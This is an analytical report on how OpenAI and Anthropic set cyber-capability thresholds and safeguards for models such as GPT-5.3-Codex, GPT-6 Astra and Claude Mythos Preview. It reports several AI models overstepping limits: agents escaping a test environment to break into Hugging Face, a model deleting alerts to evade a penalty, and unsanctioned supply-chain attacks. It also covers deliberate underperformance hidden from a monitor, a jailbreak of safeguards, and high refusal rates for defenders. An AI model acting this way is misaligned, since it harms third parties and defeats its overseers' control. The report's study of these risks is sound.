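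The framework has a marginal-risk clause of the kind that the EU's AI Office has discussed with developers. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, though a series of small reductions could satisfy them if each company stayed slightly stricter than the one before it.

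### The first model treated as High

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, which meant it would now prepare safeguards before it knew whether a model needed them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the test scores behind the warning. In a capture-the-flag contest, where the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, according to the safety report that OpenAI published with it.

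GPT-5.3-Codex followed on February 5, 2026, and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains the decision in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI used one test for each skill.

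GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag problems, which tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications that OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The models differed most on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that they had to attack without step-by-step instructions. A model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

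One scenario penalized the model for triggering too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex at first avoided the penalty by finding a key in a log and using it to delete the alerts. This was realistic tradecraft, though the testers had not intended it to be possible. After OpenAI closed that hole, the model failed the scenario.

OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary for High capability but not sufficient to prove it. The capture-the-flag problems test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real ones. Earlier models each failed at least one test, so OpenAI could rule out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule it out and treated the model as if it had reached the High threshold. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks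 (Fortune, 2026).

This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, because uncertainty leads to more safeguards. An outside evaluation shows that the uncertainty was real. The security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges.

OpenAI's safeguards then made a distinction that the threshold lacks, by sorting risky requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Complex exploitation of hardened systems is high-risk dual use, while stealing credentials or data from someone else's system without authorization is a harmful action. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced abilities, but those who often used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. The program permits authorized work that includes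 penetration testing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

This distinction is difficult to apply to millions of conversations. OpenAI tested its automated monitor on deliberately hard examples, where it caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the two higher-risk groups. The company accepted these false alarms because it preferred inconveniencing some legitimate users to missing attackers.

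Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also evaded the monitor. They spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect people who used such prompts. The framework does not specify a jailbreak success rate that would have blocked the release.

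### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusation as a possible first test of the law. The complaint was about the safeguards against misalignment that the framework lists for models at High cyber capability, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place.

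OpenAI replied that those safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

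The disputed wording is in one row of a table in the framework. In the risks column, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without stating any condition. OpenAI argues that each safeguard addresses a risk in the same row, so the autonomy condition applies to the safeguard too. This reading is possible, since the column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to the risk.

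But another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI can therefore cite a lack of autonomy as evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. It instead cited this as a reason it did not have to show that they were sufficient at all. The text supports the critics more than OpenAI, though a court might accept that the company made an honest mistake about its own table.

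OpenAI's reading helps its case only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. It had treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as having improved autonomy over long tasks, and US government testers found that it was still making progress after tens of hours. Its failure on CyScenarioBench, however, is evidence that it lacked long-range autonomy.

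The two abilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without direction. OpenAI had just concluded that it could not rule out the model automating a whole cyber operation against a defended network, and a model that could do that might well have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI could hardly argue that this promise fell outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and was therefore voluntary. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, which the definition covers. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law required little more than adopting a safety plan and being honest about it. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

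A regulator can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so a company that expects complaints of this kind has a reason to write its next framework more loosely.

### A separate framework for regulators

OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach, including where that approach goes beyond what the law requires.

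The new document combines the two legal definitions. It takes the $1 billion damage figure and the single-incident rule from California's SB 53. It also mentions more than 50 deaths, although SB 53 counts serious injuries as well. These figures follow the word "including", so they are examples of severe harm, and a smaller harm could still qualify. The document takes its description of cyber offense almost word for word from the EU code, including large-scale attacks, lower barriers to entry and greater impact for attackers.

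Because of the EU wording, OpenAI's California framework also covers attacks that people direct, but it is uncertain whether the attorney general could enforce that part.

The document sets three tiers for cyber offense:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods.
- **Tier 2:** it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. The rest of the description repeats High.
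- **Tier 3:** it meets the description of Critical.

Unlike High, Tier 2 specifies who receives the help. A tester could now ask what a small criminal group can do with the model that it could not do before. The tier still has no baseline date and doesn't define how much uplift is "substantial".

Tier 1 is very broad, covering both answers to general questions about attack methods and, in one of its examples, a coordinated campaign against several organizations. The exploit in the hospital case used a flaw the vendor had already announced, so a model that wrote it might belong in Tier 1 despite the $550 million of damage.

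The EU code requires tiers to be measurable, and OpenAI describes these as measurable thresholds. But the published descriptions contain no test scores, so an outsider cannot tell what result would move a model from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The section on safety mitigations also doesn't assign specific safeguards to tiers. In it, OpenAI promises measures suited to the model's capability and deployment, and says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Because no tier requires a specific safeguard, a complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to base on this text.

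The code requires at least one tier above the level a developer's models have reached. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, and Tier 3, the top tier, uses the same description as Critical, so the company needs a Tier 4.

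## GPT-6 Astra: the first model rated Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model's cyber capability was Critical. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, at which the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt in development. OpenAI delayed some of its work that summer, but the threshold was only one of two reasons. The other was that different OpenAI models had broken into a real company in July, before OpenAI had the test results that put Astra near Critical.

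### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. In an incident that did not involve Astra, agents taking the test escaped the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, the protections it applies when customers use a model, as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

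OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. The two-week pause affected some of Astra's training.

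Astra's results came in early August, and on the night of August 6 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

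A significant number of Astra workloads and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It rated Astra Critical on September 1, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later, it released the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

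### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the evidence. OpenAI replaced much of its older test set because the capture-the-flag problems and CVE-Bench, which had contributed to GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in February, had become too easy.

One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, the fix, a short description and standard tools, but no example attack. It earns credit for up to 16 steps toward taking control of the engine, and full credit if it can run arbitrary code in at least one of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

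OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text.

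Both versions start from known flaws, while the Critical definition is about zero-days. In the second version, Astra also found two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them in an exploit chain, which is more relevant to the definition.

Another new test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modeled on software in OpenAI's internal systems. All but one of the targets' flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

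The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from two tests on widely used products that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. The model had web access and could run up to 64 subagents. OpenAI let the experts supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research.

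In the browser test, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers.

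### Outside tests by Irregular and the UK government

Before Astra's release, the security company Irregular tested it on the multi-stage attack challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to solve. Astra solved 9 of the 10 challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser engine and an up-to-date mobile device, among other targets.

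Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser exploit worked with the browser's content sandbox turned off, so under ordinary settings an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a harder test of whole networks on December 1. The test uses a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that follows many of the usual recommendations for defense and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, has no deliberately planted weak path. AISI took five months to build it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

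AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got through in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
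| Median cost of using the model | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its networks before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, tells all organizations that the progress of frontier models has changed their risks.

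The conditions favored the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large improvement between models, but the figures do not include how long a skilled human team would have taken, so they do not measure uplift over human attackers.

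### How well the results fit the definition

A model can reach the Critical rating either by building zero-day exploits or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first route. The table shows the wording of each route next to the evidence for it.

| Element of the definition | Best evidence | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Very little |
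| "All severity levels" | Flaws ranging from tampering with text messages to taking over a database server | How wide a range is enough |
| "Many" systems | The browser, the operating system and Irregular's targets | How many is "many" |
| Hardened, critical, real-world systems | The official browser release and a hardened operating system | What counts as hardened or critical |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical help | Whether asking for a second browser attack counts |
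| New strategies from a general goal | Irregular's multi-stage challenges and, later, Zero Energy | Whether the strategies were new and the targets hardened |

The biggest disagreement is about hardened targets. OpenAI counted the browser and the operating system as hardened, while Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be correct, because the two companies tested different products under different conditions, and Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. But without a shared definition of "hardened", the two results cannot settle whether Astra meets that part of the threshold.

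It is also hard to say whether the successes count as "many." The count could be limited to the browser and the operating system, the two clear successes against products with their normal protections in place, or it could also include the database, the phone and the ten targets on Sandbox Bench. Two is not many, but attacks on a browser and an operating system used all over the world could expose more people than attacks on hundreds of obscure programs.

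The experts' second request in the browser test is a smaller problem. They told Astra to attack a different version but didn't help it do so. A criminal with no technical knowledge could probably have made the same request after an attack failed. Astra easily meets the looser reading of "without human intervention", which is that nobody guides each step.

The second route had less support in September. Irregular's challenges tested long attacks, but the definition also requires new strategies against hardened targets. Zero Energy provided better evidence three months later, because the models found paths that the network's builders had not planned. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

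Still, Zero Energy had no active defenders. For a similar reason, OpenAI had refused in February to call its own simulated networks hardened. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so there is little sign that Astra had become better at avoiding detection. A network with an alert security team could therefore be much harder for Astra than Zero Energy was.

Overall, the rating was reasonable. The browser attack showed an ability close to the one the threshold describes, and it would have made little sense to wait for agreement on how many systems count as "many". But the decision depended on OpenAI's judgment of the evidence as a whole, and another company could have read "many" and "hardened" strictly and rated the same model High.

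### The threshold, the incident and the pause

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the pause. On August 18, it said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical capability, and it included the two-week training pause in that slowdown. In September, it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. According to the system card, OpenAI likewise imposed strict controls after the incident, then added more once Astra looked likely to reach Critical. Axios reported that OpenAI denied the new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in.

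The incident was probably the main cause of the two-week pause. The threshold more clearly explains the delay to Astra's release and the extra controls on work with the model. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After August 7, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

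It is harder to tell whether the threshold or the break-in led OpenAI to delay the large training run. The run was for a future version of Astra, so the threshold mattered. But OpenAI was waiting for a more secure training environment and better evidence that its models would behave as intended, and the break-in had exposed weaknesses in both.

The incident also shows a limit of the threshold, because models that OpenAI had not rated Critical broke into a real company. A halt that starts at Critical could not have prevented this, and the safeguards used on public releases did not help because OpenAI had turned them off for the test.

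### Whether OpenAI halted development

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would instead slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and said the framework required this. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI listed work it was pausing but did not declare a complete halt. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the stricter controls.

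Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began on September 1, when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, then no halt was needed, because OpenAI already had safeguards it considered sufficient. The weakness of this reading is that a developer could avoid ever having to halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment.

The other possible date is August 7. When OpenAI could not rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as High, and the same approach would have meant treating Astra as Critical from that day. OpenAI could answer that it specified the necessary controls in its announcement and stopped any work that did not meet them. But on August 18 it described requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, which suggests that the standard was incomplete on August 7.

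OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It makes sense to stop unsafe work while letting isolated and monitored work continue, particularly when some of that work is safety testing. But a company that continues training and testing a model has not halted its development in the ordinary sense of the word. A clause allowing a partial halt and stating which work could continue would have avoided the problem.

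Outsiders also cannot check whether the safeguards met a Critical standard, because OpenAI did not publish one in advance. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal and withholds some details that could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Separating attackers from defenders

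The Critical definition does not distinguish attack from defense, so OpenAI had to make the distinction in its safeguards. It planned them around three scenarios: a worm that exploits a widely deployed system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, it asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needed. OpenAI thus rated the model with a function-based threshold, then used harm and uplift to decide what its safeguards had to prevent.

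The first layer is refusal. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around the cyber rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, Astra also refuses most of the dual-use work it would do for other users.

A second layer checks conversations as they happen. A fast classifier picks out material related to cyber or biological risks, and a more capable model decides whether to block it. Some systems also check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output before the text reaches the user. For people outside the trusted access program, the monitor blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and help with chaining exploits. Four outside firms looked for serious ways around these safeguards and found none that met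 OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search found additional jailbreaks that gave users help with exploits, and the company tried to fix those jailbreaks.

The third layer, vetted access, comes closest to separating attackers from defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access on August 10, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defense and some offensive tasks.

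OpenAI requires more than an interest in security from applicants, and considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page written for an earlier model, counts dual-use activity as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or goes beyond it. The US export rules and President Trump's order on AI apply a similar test.

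What Astra will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. It completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, which is for vetted users. For authorized simulations of attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks in finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

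A team like Calif's would therefore have had little success with Astra under standard access, but probably could have done the work with Daybreak Blue. The exploit would be the same either way, so OpenAI is relying on what it knows about the people making the request.

### The cost to legitimate security work

OpenAI acknowledged before the release that Astra's safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue. The company also warned that its monitors might stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones that had nothing to do with security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex could sometimes review the action and continue, but tasks run through the API would stop.

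Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had already been getting high refusal rates from frontier models. The people who maintain a widely used free program may also have trouble with the vetting process, even though a flaw in their software could affect millions of machines. Individuals can apply, but a security company can usually document its work and its authority to test a system more easily.

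There are good reasons to accept safeguards that block some defensive work. An attacker needs only one usable exploit, and a defender who is refused can apply for access or use another tool. But if attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere, restrictions on Astra will mostly slow down people who follow the rules. OpenAI's figures do not show how much defensive work the safeguards prevented or how many attacks they stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards are set at the right level.

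### Astra's own behavior

Vetting users does not help when a model attacks on its own initiative, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorized actions by Astra as a separate danger and requires a special alignment test before internal use. It also accepted that the framework required safeguards inside the company, which it had not done in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It cited both Astra's cyber capability and its ability to act autonomously.

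OpenAI built a test based on the break-in, giving models some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and placing a tempting alternative target in the test system. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the alternative target in about 55% of cases. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and does not prove that Astra would respect other limits.

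A finding from outside OpenAI supports that caution. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. Astra's good record on one kind of forbidden target evidently did not extend to every situation.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can stop a task that appears to exceed the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over that reasoning. In one experiment, testers told both models to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

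Researchers had instructed Astra to deceive them, so the experiment does not show that it would do so unprompted. The experiment still matters for capability thresholds, because a model that secretly held back in a cyber test could be rated less capable than it is. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this.

### The promised revision

On August 18, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to connect safeguards across training and deployment, and to account for the abilities of future models and the settings in which they operate. The first aim addresses a clear lesson of the Hugging Face incident, in which models did damage during a test. In that announcement, OpenAI did not promise a new definition of cyber capability, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the April 2025 definition of Critical.

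A revision will have to deal with models that are already Critical. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November, although it broke into Zero Energy in just over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. The framework has no cyber level above Critical, so OpenAI could release a series of much more capable models without any of them crossing a new threshold.

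## Anthropic's treatment of cyber capability and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of what the model could do to computer systems, gave access only to selected organizations for defensive use. Anthropic's main safety policy had no cyber threshold at the time. OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra five months later, rated that model against written capability levels.

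### Cyber operations in version 2 of the policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. A model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold or if Anthropic could not show that it was below one.

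Cyber operations had no threshold and were the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic described the capability as being able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. The description mixes all three styles of definition, since "enhance" suggests uplift, "automate" is a function and "destructive" refers to harm. It does not specify a minimum severity, a baseline or an attacker.

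Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a threshold for cyber capability. It did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should follow. It also thought that by the time a model had dangerous cyber abilities, stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. For weapons, however, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

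The distinction is reasonable, because a hospital can use a model to find and fix security flaws in its own network, while a recipe for a nerve agent does little to protect anyone from nerve agents. This makes a cyber threshold harder to set, but a threshold could still have described a model that finds flaws much faster than defenders can fix them.

Anthropic promised to test its models before or after release, consult experts, record notable results and consider giving access in tiers or phases. It hoped to set a threshold for cyber capability in a later version of its policy. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) still listed cybersecurity among the risks it studied, separately from the risks that had thresholds.

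By that autumn, AI systems had come close to what the entry described. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against government agencies and technology companies (recounted in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). The campaign did not fully match the entry, because spying is not "destructive" in the ordinary sense, but it had much in common with the example about large intrusions. The next version of the policy would have been a natural place for the threshold.

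### Version 3 drops the entry

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. It covers four kinds of capability: making known types of chemical or biological weapons, making new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research in key fields. Cyber operations are not among them.

Anthropic did not announce this change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared the old commitments with the new ones and found that Anthropic had not replaced the list that contained cyber operations, or mentioned its removal in the post about the rewrite. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of this work, but anyone can check the finding by reading the two versions. Such omissions are common across the industry, where developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes to their frameworks.

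The announcement explained the rewrite in general terms. Anthropic wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could meet whatever its competitors did. It also argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. These reasons explain why the new version dropped a promise to pause, but not why it also dropped the cyber entry, which had only committed Anthropic to testing models and considering limits on access.

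The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noticed that "Cyber Operations is fully gone" and wondered whether Anthropic had removed the category because its models would meet any test of it. Anthropic may equally have thought that a separate document it had written for regulators now covered the subject.

More broadly, he criticizes version 3 for not requiring anything to happen before a release. Anthropic promises a strong argument that certain risks are under control, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. The policy does not require even that argument for cyber capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that Anthropic still evaluates cyber capability but does not commit to adding safeguards when the results reach a specified level.

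The summaries of the three later revisions in Anthropic's (2026) version history do not mention cyber capability. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

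### The compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The framework covers cyber offense and sorts model capabilities into tiers. Anthropic had little choice about including cyber offense, because the EU code requires signatories to assess it and set measurable tiers.

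Jackson and colleagues report that the December version's cyber tiers refer to novelty, persistence and the extent of automation. These criteria concern how an attack works, so they are closer to a function-based definition than a harm-based one. They also leave a great deal to the tester's judgment. For example, a model that adapts a published exploit to a slightly different product has done something new in one sense, but the tester would have to decide whether it is novel enough to count.

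Zhang (2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*) searched the safety policies of twelve developers for descriptions of people who might misuse their models. Anthropic's March 2026 framework described people who might seek help with a weapon, including individuals with an undergraduate science degree. It did not describe cyber attackers, so testers cannot tell from it whose uplift to measure.

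| Date | Document | Treatment of cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Listed for investigation, without a threshold |
| December 2025 | Compliance framework 1 | Risk tiers |
| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Entry removed |
| March 2026 | Compliance framework 1.1 | Tiers revised |
| June and July 2026 | Compliance framework 1.2 and 2 | No change to the cyber tiers in the changelog |

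The March revision is hard to assess. In its changelog, Anthropic attributes the revision to "evolving threat models and capability assessments", without indicating whether the cyber tiers became stricter or looser. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions from the framework's website, so readers could no longer compare the versions. The comparison matters more because Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, six days before the revision. The company may have tightened the tiers in response to the new model, or raised their thresholds so that the model fell below one.

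When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not "quietly" abandon such commitments as their models improved. Two months later, it removed the cyber entry from its voluntary policy without comment, which is good evidence for that argument. The law kept cyber risks in the compliance framework, although it lets Anthropic set its own threshold for them.

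### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic described the model's abilities in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, a public set, and the model solved each one on the first attempt. The result mainly showed that Cybench had become too easy to measure further progress.

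A simulated attack on a company network was more informative. The newsletter writer kenhuangus reports that it would have taken an expert more than ten hours, and that no earlier frontier model had completed it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack alone on at least a small, weakly defended company network, which is not a hardened target by OpenAI's standards.

The model's discovery of unknown flaws was stronger evidence of danger. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that, by Anthropic's count, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used operating systems, browsers and other software in about a month of tests. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a computer.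 *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US policy institute IAPS, identifies the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as the model's most significant advance.

The total is less certain than the individual examples, because Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the thousands of flaws it had validated. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had patched the flaws described above, so those were real. Finding and exploiting flaws in Linux without help would almost certainly have been enough for a High rating under OpenAI's definitions.

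### The decision to restrict access

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's dual-use abilities, especially in cybersecurity, according to *Section 1*, a summary of the system card's introduction. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to let partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation use the model to secure their software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

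One reason to restrict access was that 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. A public release that day could have let attackers look for the same flaws before maintainers fixed them. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, but it also meant that Anthropic chose which defenders benefited. A small company that wrote its own software and belonged to neither group had to wait.

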